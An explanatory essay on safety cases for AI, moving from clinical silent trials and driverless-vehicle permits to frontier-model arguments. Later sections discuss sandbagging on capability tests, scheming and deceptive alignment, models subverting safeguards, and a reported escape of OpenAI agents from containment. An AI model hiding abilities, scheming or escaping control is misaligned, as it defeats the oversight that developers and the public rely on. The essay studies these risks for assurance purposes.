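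One sample claim in the Adelard templates is that two cameras, each of which detects 85% of vehicles, will both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time. This assumes that the cameras fail independently, and the template asks for test results that demonstrate it. If their failures had the hospital's correlation of 0.11, the figure would be 3.7%. Adding more channels does not remove the problem. Five independent sensors that each find 90% of objects would find 99.1% by majority vote. But if every sensor misses the same 5% of objects, the vote cannot find more than 95%, even with fifty sensors.

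Redundancy can also increase false alarms. Each of the hospital's classifiers wrongly labels 8% of routine images as urgent. If these errors are independent, the pair will move about 15% of routine images forward, which exceeds the 10% limit.

Retraining can change the correlation after engineers have measured it. In another TIGARS experiment, a classifier labelled computer-network sessions as harmless or as attacks. Retraining it with more data raised its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions from 97.7% to 99%, but it now got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right. These made up nearly half of its roughly 1,700 remaining errors. If another channel had also got those 784 sessions wrong, the pair could have become less safe even though the classifier had improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test whether this happens with a camera and a lidar.

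### Tasks without a simple checker

A checker is useful only where an answer is easier to check than to produce. No conventional program can confirm from an X-ray that a lung has not collapsed, because if programmers could write one, the task would not have needed machine learning. The hospital's second classifier can examine the X-ray, but it is as hard to assure as the first.

The surrounding system can still carry part of the hospital's argument. The queue rule supports the claim that no image waits more than four hours, whatever the classifier outputs. It cannot support the claim that radiologists reach urgent images sooner, which matters because a patient with a collapsed lung could come to harm in much less than four hours. If the classifier issued diagnoses that no person checked, the surrounding system could support even less of the argument. Software could confirm that the patient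 is an adult and that the image came from an approved machine, but not that the diagnosis is right.

Recommending drug doses falls between these cases. A conventional program can block any dose above a fixed maximum, which prevents the worst overdoses, but it cannot detect when a permitted dose is wrong for a particular patient.

How well generated text can be checked depends on how formal it is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a language model writes program code, a conventional verifier can try to prove it correct and may return a counterexample if the proof fails. Ordinary prose has no such test, so they suggest checking it with a different kind of AI system, such as one that reasons from a human-written model of the subject, or restricting the language model to a text that the user supplies. They expect only limited assurance from these measures. Developers of a general-purpose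 model also don't know how people will use it, so they cannot list the specific hazards. Their guards can therefore enforce only broad requirements, such as staying within the law.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the unreliability of language models to their lack of an explicit world model, though they accept that implicit ones may emerge from training. A safety argument can be made without settling whether they do, because a conventional checker cannot read an implicit model, even an accurate one.

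People often call such controls guardrails. When the University of York announced its white paper *AI Guardrails* in December 2024, it asked whether this idea is over-simplistic and how safety engineering could help people control risk in more specific and detailed ways, especially in general-purpose AI. The doubt is reasonable, because a guardrail could be any of the four designs, and each relies on a different assumption. If a developer's guardrail against dangerous medical advice is a second language model that reads every answer, the developer has built a redundant channel and needs evidence of how often the two models make the same mistake.

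## The view that a model should only predict until people have confirmed it

Conventional software cannot check the X-ray classifier's labels, but a radiologist can, and one already reads every image at the invented hospital. The hospital could install the classifier, hide its labels and leave the queue in order of arrival. Whenever a radiologist finished a report, the software would compare it with the hidden label. After a few months the hospital would know how often the classifier was right about its patients, and no patient would have waited longer because of a wrong label.

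Clinical researchers call this a silent trial, or shadow mode. Staged deployment begins with a silent trial and then allows the model to do more at each stage, conditional on evidence from the stage before.

There are strong reasons to work this way. A silent trial samples from real use, so nobody has to guess the operational profile. Unlike the road testing Kalra and Paddock considered, it yields evidence before the model's mistakes can hurt anyone. It also tests the whole installation, including scanners, file formats and network connections that may have changed since the archive was compiled.

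Nuclear operators already need an adequate safety case before each stage of a plant's life. In staged deployment, each stage should also produce evidence for the next, so that the safety case grows as the model gains authority.

### Five levels of authority

In medicine, the steps of the ladder are usually studies. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages: development on past data, validation on data from other places and times, a silent trial, early studies with clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after deployment. In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026) also place silent evaluation directly after work on past data, and they call for an ethics review and stress tests before the next stage.

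For a safety case it is more useful to divide the ladder by what the model may do. For the X-ray classifier, the levels might look like this:

| What the classifier may do | What the hospital records | Claim this supports | Reason to move up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label past images | Labels and archived diagnoses | It was accurate on the archive | It meets a pass mark set in advance | The archive no longer resembles current patients |
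| Label live images silently | Hidden labels, radiologists' reports, late or missing images | It is accurate on current patients and equipment | Enough confirmed cases, overall and for each important kind of case | Accuracy well below the archive test |
| Show its labels while radiologists choose what to read next | Their choices, reading times, overlooked findings | Radiologists who see the labels work at least as safely as before | They reach urgent images sooner and overlook no more findings | They overlook more findings in images labelled routine |
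| Propose moving an image forward, for a member of staff to approve | Approvals, refusals, later diagnoses | Its proposals are nearly always right | Refusals are rare, and most prove unnecessary on review | Justified refusals become more common |
| Reorder the queue itself, for adult chest X-rays from approved machines | Waiting times, later diagnoses, alarms | Reordering is acceptably safe within these limits | Silent results for another machine or group of patients | A serious miss, or a change in software, equipment or patients |

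Suppose the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, of which 20 are urgent. A silent trial would take 20 days to collect 400 urgent images, as many as the archive test used. The archive had no images from the new X-ray machine, which would need about 60 days to produce 400 urgent ones.

A silent trial cannot test all four hazards in the hospital's safety case. It measures mislabelling directly, and the hospital can replay the queue with the hidden labels to find the longest wait. But radiologists never see the labels during the trial, so the hospital has to show them the labels to find out whether they read images labelled routine less carefully.

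*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a model is an intervention on patients, so the model's value depends on how it changes decisions and outcomes. An accurate label may change nothing if the radiologist was about to open that image anyway. *TRIAGE*, on evidence for diagnostic AI, similarly separates silent evaluation from studies of how predictions affect clinicians, which can reveal alert fatigue and excessive trust in the software.

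The hospital also has to keep the model fixed while collecting the evidence. Longo and colleagues advise against letting a clinical model retrain itself without supervision, because it may start to behave in ways that nobody has validated. A retrained classifier should go back to silent prediction, even if its supplier calls the new version a minor update.

### Confirmation and approval

In a silent trial, the radiologist reaches a judgement without seeing the classifier's. When the two agree, that is evidence that the classifier is right, although the radiologist can also be mistaken. A member of staff who approves a proposed move has already seen the label and may agree because of it. A log of 10,000 approvals is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than 10,000 blind confirmations.

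Approvals also leave out some of the most dangerous errors. If the classifier labels a collapsed lung as routine, it proposes no move, so there is nothing to approve or refuse. The hospital learns of the miss only when a radiologist reaches the image, so it has to link the approval log to the later reports.

Giving the model more authority thus removes the best source of evidence. The hospital could keep some of that evidence by hiding the model's labels on a random 5% of images and leaving those images in order of arrival. At 20 urgent images a day, this gives one blind confirmation of an urgent case each day. The hospital would detect a large drop in accuracy within months, but would need more than eight years to collect the 2,995 cases required to support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000.

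Even a silent trial raises a patient safety question, because the hidden label will sometimes be right when the radiologist is wrong. The hospital can have a second radiologist review any disagreements the same day, provided it keeps the first radiologist's report as the blind confirmation.

### A kidney model that flagged every scan

A trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children shows how badly a test on archived data can mislead. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) studied infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve on their own, and others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and may add tests using catheters and radioactive tracers. The team wanted a model to predict from early ultrasound images which kidneys would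 need an operation.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The original data consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUC of 0.90. It flagged 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 69% of the others.

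The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated their patients as usual, while a research team ran the model on the images from each visit and kept its predictions from the clinicians. The researchers then recorded which patients had surgery and used that as the correct answer. On 523 scans from 150 patients, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50.

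The team suspected three changes in the data. The patients' average age had fallen from 61 weeks to 35. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right had risen from 36% to 42%. The image format had changed from JPEG to PNG.

Telling the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the AUC only to 0.51, and variations reached at most 0.57. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. Kwong and colleagues list all three changes as causes, but in their results the file format accounts for nearly all of the drop in AUC.

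The team had measured that recovery on the same scans in which they found the fault, so it still needed a fresh test. They retrained the model on the original and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 when the model used age and side as well as the images, and 0.92 when it used the images alone.

The final model flagged at least 97% of the obstructed kidneys, but also nearly half of the others, so only about one flagged scan in five came from a kidney that needed surgery. It might still spare some infants invasive tests. The 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 patients, so the evidence on misses is thin. Even if the model had missed none of 28 independent patients, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 10%. The model found every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were just six such scans.

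Joshi and colleagues think the team could have saved time by comparing the two groups of patients before the trial. They are probably right about age and side, but less clearly right about the file format, because the team had put both sets of images through the same cropping and normalisation and had some reason to think them equivalent. In a safety case for the original model, it would have been wrong to infer performance on live patients from the result of 0.90, even though that result was correct.

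The fault was also visible before anyone knew which infants needed surgery, since a model that flags every kidney is plainly broken. Records of the predictions alone can reveal subtler problems too. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) describes a stroke model for which 95% of the positive predictions came from one manufacturer's scanners, while the negative predictions were split evenly between two manufacturers. The team traced this to an imbalance in their data.

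### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

Seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester went further and used a silent run in a safety case. Their commercial system can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and they had to choose which of these should prompt urgent reporting for possible lung cancer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how they chose.

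They measured how many cancers each choice of findings would catch using images from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer whose original X-ray reports had noted an abnormality. To measure how many X-rays each choice would prioritize, they ran the system in shadow mode on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024.

| Findings that trigger priority | Cancers prioritised | Live X-rays prioritised |
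|---|---|---|
| 18 high-priority findings with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| All 41 high-priority findings | 97.3% | 37.9% |
| 32 findings selected by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |

The trusts settled on the 32 findings. According to Bramley and colleagues, the silent run informed the system's settings and the safety case prepared under DCB0160, the NHS standard for organisations that deploy health software.

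For that safety case, the silent run is good evidence about workload but weak evidence about missed cancers, because nobody confirmed the live cases one by one. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of them had a detectable cancer, and took the detection rate from the older group. They did this because cancers are rare in these referrals and a short trial leaves no time to follow patients up. Confirming every live case would have found only about 138 cancers. At that rate, the trusts would need more than three and a half years of referrals to collect 2,995.

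The 95.9% is also likely to be too high. It excludes cancers that the original radiologist did not notice, and the clinicians chose the 32 findings after seeing how common each one was in the same images later used to calculate the score. One author works for the system's supplier. The paper estimates that 99.95% of the X-rays without priority would be free of detectable cancer, but it assumes that only 1% of all the X-rays show detectable cancer, so the figure would be 99% even if the system prioritised nothing.

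### Silent trials without agreed rules

Hospitals have run silent trials for years without agreeing on their purpose. Lu and colleagues used theirs, which they called shadow inference, to test whether a model worked with the hospital's systems and to gather feedback. Kwong and colleagues used theirs to measure accuracy, time the software and survey families about its use. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see silent trials as a way to supply local evidence of performance, equity and safety. They consider the lack of such evidence a major gap.

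A 2026 review led by Lana Tikhomirov found large differences in how researchers conduct silent trials. Some reported measures of no clinical use, and others gave the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinic, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). There are no formal guidelines, though an international project, CANAIRI, is drafting some. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also finds silent evaluation useful but not yet standardised.

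McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory. The guidance ought to come first, because without it a hospital could meet the requirement with the kind of minimal trial that the review criticises. Kwong and colleagues offer a starting point, a list of questions about changes in the data, bias, feasibility, and the attitudes of patients and staff. The list has no criteria for passing, so two hospitals could answer every question and still disagree about whether a model was ready.

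### Permits for driverless vehicles

Developers of driving software can run it passively while a person drives, and compare its planned moves with the driver's. They learn less from this than a hospital learns from running an X-ray classifier passively, because a car's movements change what it meets next, while a label doesn't change the X-ray. If the software would have turned left and the driver went straight on, nobody finds out what would have happened after the turn. Developers can test passively whether the software recognises a cyclist, but they eventually have to let it drive to find out whether it drives safely around one.

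California therefore issues permits in stages, according to who can take over control of the vehicle. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. The rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

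The rules require a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. Sidley says applicants must submit a "comprehensive description" of it, and the department will review it, possibly with outside experts. This brings California closer to the nuclear model than most other places that allow driverless vehicles. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes a lawyer who counts at least 26 states with less prescriptive rules.

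Fixing the mileage in advance prevents a manufacturer from stopping as soon as the results look good, but the required mileage is small. A light vehicle needs 50,000 miles at each phase, and Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death is 5,500 times that. If a type of event never happens in 50,000 miles, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it happens less than about once every 17,000 miles. An assessor can learn something from this about cars that stop dead in traffic but almost nothing about fatal crashes, so the safety case needs other evidence for those. Mileage is also not an acceptance criterion in itself, since a car can drive badly for 50,000 miles.

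California can also narrow a permission it has already granted. Manufacturers must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and the department can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates. In November 2026 it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo was already running a commercial service, so it had passed the testing phases long before. The ban narrowed its operating domain, and Waymo would now have to account for those incidents in a safety case for freeway driving.

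The ladder for heavy trucks is newer and less secure. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the department over the rules in August 2026 (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Days later, the department issued the developers Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test such trucks (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that robotaxi companies also face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged.

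### How many confirmations are enough

Clinical researchers developed silent trials mainly to prepare for clinical trials. Kwong and colleagues call their silent trial a bridge to a clinical trial and do not present it as part of an assurance case. Bramley and colleagues do connect the two, using their results in an NHS safety case, and California requires both staged testing and a safety case. Neither sets a number of confirmed predictions after which a model may do more than predict. California counts miles instead, and hospitals have no formal guidelines that set a number.

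The failure-free bounds can supply one, once the hospital has chosen a limit on misses and a confidence level. The table assumes 95% confidence, 20 urgent images a day, and a radiologist who is always right.

| Claim about urgent images | Blind confirmations needed, with no misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% missed | 59 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1% missed | 299 | 15 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 missed | 2,995 | 150 days |
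| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 missed | 29,956 | About 4 years |

The right row depends on what the classifier will do next. A limit of 5% may be enough to show its labels to radiologists who still choose what to read, but letting it reorder the queue on its own might require a limit of 1 in 1,000. The hospital should keep the labels hidden until it has enough evidence for the strictest claim it expects to make. If it showed them after 59 confirmations, the radiologists would no longer be judging blind while it gathered the rest.

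A supplier may not allow enough time for this. If it releases a new version every four months, each version will be out of date before it reaches 150 days. The hospital could then refuse some updates, settle for a weaker claim, or argue that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. The safety case would need to support that argument separately.

Waiting 150 days also means that about 3,000 people with urgent findings would pass through the queue in order of arrival. If the classifier is as good as the hospital hopes, some of them will have waited longer than necessary. A hospital whose radiologists read every image within the hour can easily accept that delay, but one with a backlog of several days may reasonably decide to show the labels sooner and make a more modest claim.

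## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The hospital can count confirmed predictions because its classifier performs one task on one kind of image, and a radiologist can usually tell whether the result was right. Developers of general-purpose frontier models have no single task to measure this way. People use the same model to draft letters, fix computer programs and ask about their medical scans, and they would often disagree about what a correct answer is.

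A frontier model also has no bounded operating domain. The hospital's top claim covers adult chest X-rays from three machines, so an assessor knows which images to ask for. A frontier model accepts almost any text. The engineers who wrote requirements for the stop-sign detector knew its purpose before they collected any images, but a frontier model's developers learn much of what it can do by testing it after training. Users discover more by connecting it to other software.

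Whether a model's answer does harm depends on who receives it. An accurate description of a flaw in a water company's software would help an engineer repair it and a criminal exploit it. An assessor can learn little about this danger from an error rate, because the most harmful answers may be correct.

### Four kinds of argument

Much of the later work builds on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, in which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask how a developer could argue that its models won't cause a catastrophe. They mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period, the deployment window, is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%.

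The developer starts by describing everything it plans to deploy, including the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. It then makes specific claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the server, in place of the vague claim that nothing catastrophic will happen. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, it divides the system into subsystems, for example one AI agent and the classifier that checks its outputs. It argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and finally that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

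For each subsystem, the developer can use four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the model could not cause the outcome because of the monitoring, containment and other restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the outcome, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

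Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. They describe sixteen arguments and rate each for how practical it is now, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful models. None receives the top rating on all three. Trustworthiness arguments are especially hard to make, because users may together put more effort into making a model misbehave than its testers did, and testing may never include a rare input that causes disaster.

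In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. By development they mean design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards. They also consider a wider range of harms than Clymer and colleagues, including helping people make weapons. But they acknowledge that there is "still little clarity" about what a safety case for a frontier model would look like.

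The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since written several templates and sketches with outside colleagues. One is based on the model's inability to cause harm, another on control measures meant to prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it, and a third on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Each covers only part of the argument a developer would need to make.

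### An inability argument, from claim to test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks in the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. The argument's main claim is that deploying a given model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it treats known kinds of attack separately from novel ones.

For known kinds of risk, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, the AI model enables a person with no technical expertise to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues begin with attacks that need the least skill, since an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

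Nobody can responsibly test this on a real power station, so the developer needs substitute tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer has to use expert opinion or experiments to show that success in these exercises is a strong sign of success against real targets. The developer can then test the model alone, test it with a person overseeing it, or measure how much better people do with its help.

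Suppose a model is tested on 60 vulnerability-finding tasks, and apprentices solve 40% of such tasks. The model solves 12, or 20%, and novices do no better with its help. With these invented numbers, the argument from the test result to the claim would be as follows.

| Step in the argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The model is worse than an apprentice at tasks like these | The difference is not due to chance |
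| It would do no better for a determined attacker | The testers got its best performance |
| It is worse than an apprentice at finding real vulnerabilities | The tasks resemble real systems |
| It cannot raise a novice to an apprentice's level | The novices in the trial used it as well as real attackers would |
| It poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack | The developer has covered every important risk model, and risks that are acceptable one by one remain acceptable together |

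The first step is fairly well supported. If the 60 tasks are a representative sample, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model solves fewer than about 30% of such tasks, which is below the apprentices' 40%.

The second step is much harder to defend. Clymer and colleagues require that the model fail the tasks even after fine-tuning, or further training on how to do them. In their view, failure after training on human demonstrations is strong evidence of inability, but only for the strategies demonstrated. Attackers might also write better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a long task. Developers know about this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared their safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that the policies included evaluations meant to elicit a model's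 full capabilities.

Even the number of attempts matters. Suppose the model succeeds at a difficult task in 2% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will almost always record a failure. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Adding another thousand tasks to the test would give the developer a much tighter estimate of the model's success rate in one attempt, but that rate would still be the wrong measure for judging the attacker.

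The same step would also fail for a model that recognises tests. If the model does badly whenever a task looks like a capture-the-flag exercise, its 20% score measures only its behaviour in exercises. Researchers call intentional underperformance sandbagging, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed it among capabilities that could pose severe risks but needed more research. More tests of the same kind would repeat the error, whereas testing the X-ray classifier on images from a new machine will show how well it reads them.

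Fine-tuning may recover an ability that a model does not show in ordinary tests, but the developer would need evidence that it does so reliably. The developer could train a model to hide a known ability, then check how much of it fine-tuning brings back. Success would support the method for that kind of hiding, though a model might learn to hide an ability in some other way.

An inability argument also holds only for a limited time. Better scaffolding can make a model more capable during deployment, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers monitor such advances and reassess. More importantly, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that future systems will probably become too capable for anyone to make an inability argument, and that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will need trustworthiness arguments.

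In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, at least, could hardly argue in a safety case that models this capable are unable to help with a serious cyberattack.

### The criticism from York

Feakins et al. think that researchers working on frontier models use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justify safety cases partly by their long use in dangerous industries. This record is a good reason to adopt them for AI only if developers also adopt the practices behind it.

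In their view, the main missing practice is hazard analysis throughout a system's life. Aircraft engineers reduce the chance of an accident through design decisions, and test flights are one check among many. In the work on frontier models, the developer typically finishes the model, looks for dangerous behaviour and argues that the model is safe because none was found. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and say only that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions.

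A developer that analysed hazards earlier might remove material about weapons from the training data or reject a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Researchers at AISI have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that dividing the work this way hides how decisions at one stage affect the next.

They also question which harms a safety case should cover. Safety researchers already recognise the hazard of a developer giving a model a subtly wrong goal. If a safety case covers only catastrophes, it's unclear whether this hazard belongs in it when the likely damage is a few million dollars, and who would decide.

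Feakins and colleagues found a claim with evidence but no argument in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is in the template's second half, which covers novel attacks. The three pieces of evidence directly below it are that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can respond effectively.

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into hard standards where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case has to remain flexible, but this objection is less persuasive, because working regimes already combine safety cases with prescriptive rules, as Wilkinson found in the offshore industry. Feakins and colleagues have a better point about risk cases, in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to review a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins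 and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

### The alternative, and a reply

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events. The first is that the model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Each event has separate goals for development, deployment and the period after deployment, with evidence under each goal.

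One example safety case traces a model's ability to help with weapons to its training data, which is too large to filter completely. The developer therefore uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer also uses deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further.

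A reviewer could use this structure to ask what the developer did at each stage and why, which is harder with the 2024 templates. The example is still far from a usable safety case. Its evidence comes from published research and includes no results for a particular model. The risk owner in the weapons example accepts an increase in sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) as a side effect of training on human feedback, but nobody estimates how much weapons risk remains.

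Feakins and colleagues face a similar problem with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. They cite research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains. At a rate of 0.5%, a million comparable tasks would produce 5,000 instances. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. They agree that deriving safety requirements is among the hardest parts of the work, because the industry has no standards to derive them from. They hope to develop the example further, perhaps with broader frameworks such as York's BIG Argument.

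Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that no ready methodology existed for frontier models, and that a safety case covering every risk throughout a system's life did not seem feasible. They wanted to write down the argument that developers were already making implicitly when they tested and released a model, which would allow other people to find its weak step.

There are also good arguments against demanding evidence from development. If a model cannot help with an attack, it doesn't matter how carefully its developer trained it. Careful training is also poor evidence that an ability is absent, for the same reason that Kläs and colleagues don't count it towards a failure rate. Developers also cannot analyse every hazard at the design stage if they discover some of the model's abilities only afterwards.

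This reply works for inability arguments and becomes weaker as those arguments stop applying. To argue that a capable model will behave well, a developer needs evidence about what its training rewarded. The Hugging Face breach also supports the York position, because the harm came from models that OpenAI was still testing. A safety case that covered only their release would have come too late.

The missing argument about novel attacks is easier to supply. Goemans and colleagues explain in their text that nobody can list unknown attacks in advance, so the developer has to watch for them and respond. This is reasonable, but it only supports the weaker claim that the developer would notice a novel attack and limit the damage. Even that is doubtful if the developer has published the model's weights, since it can't take back the copies. If Goemans and colleagues had included the argument in their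 diagram, they would probably have noticed that their claim was too strong.

### What developers and the EU code now require

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models and called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because AI systems develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. The Indian Express reported that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model inside or outside the company. They also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which work must stop.

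Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, a team writes a structured safety argument before a major reinforcement learning run. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes reviews by the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews.

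Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. The hospital's list of four hazards has the same weakness, but the hospital can at least observe everything that happens to an image.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model advances. This is closer to nuclear practice and to what the York researchers want. But the change took only seven weeks, and a company can introduce safety cases that are less rigorous than nuclear ones. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

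On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to writing an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the commitment, which was to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases.

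Google DeepMind also included safety cases in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reached an alert threshold, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the company's response plan.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write something close to a safety case, though the code does not require a document by that name. This model report justifies why the systemic risks are acceptable and states when that justification would no longer hold. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the code and with a Californian law. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

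### Whether anyone has reviewed a complete case

No developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model, so no outsider has published a review of one. The public documents are templates, sketches and worked examples. Feakins and colleagues found that none of the work they surveyed had gone through formal peer review. The SMIRK team, by contrast, published its entire safety case, but only for a simulated system.

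OpenAI's new outside assessors may come closest. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments that it said would complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
- strong tests do not produce subversion;
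- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These could serve as sub-claims in a trustworthiness argument. Two of them concern evidence from training and internal use that a test just before release would not provide. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

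Only Transluce's announced access explicitly includes safety case documentation. Its first assessment lasts six weeks and concerns the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can use employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently.

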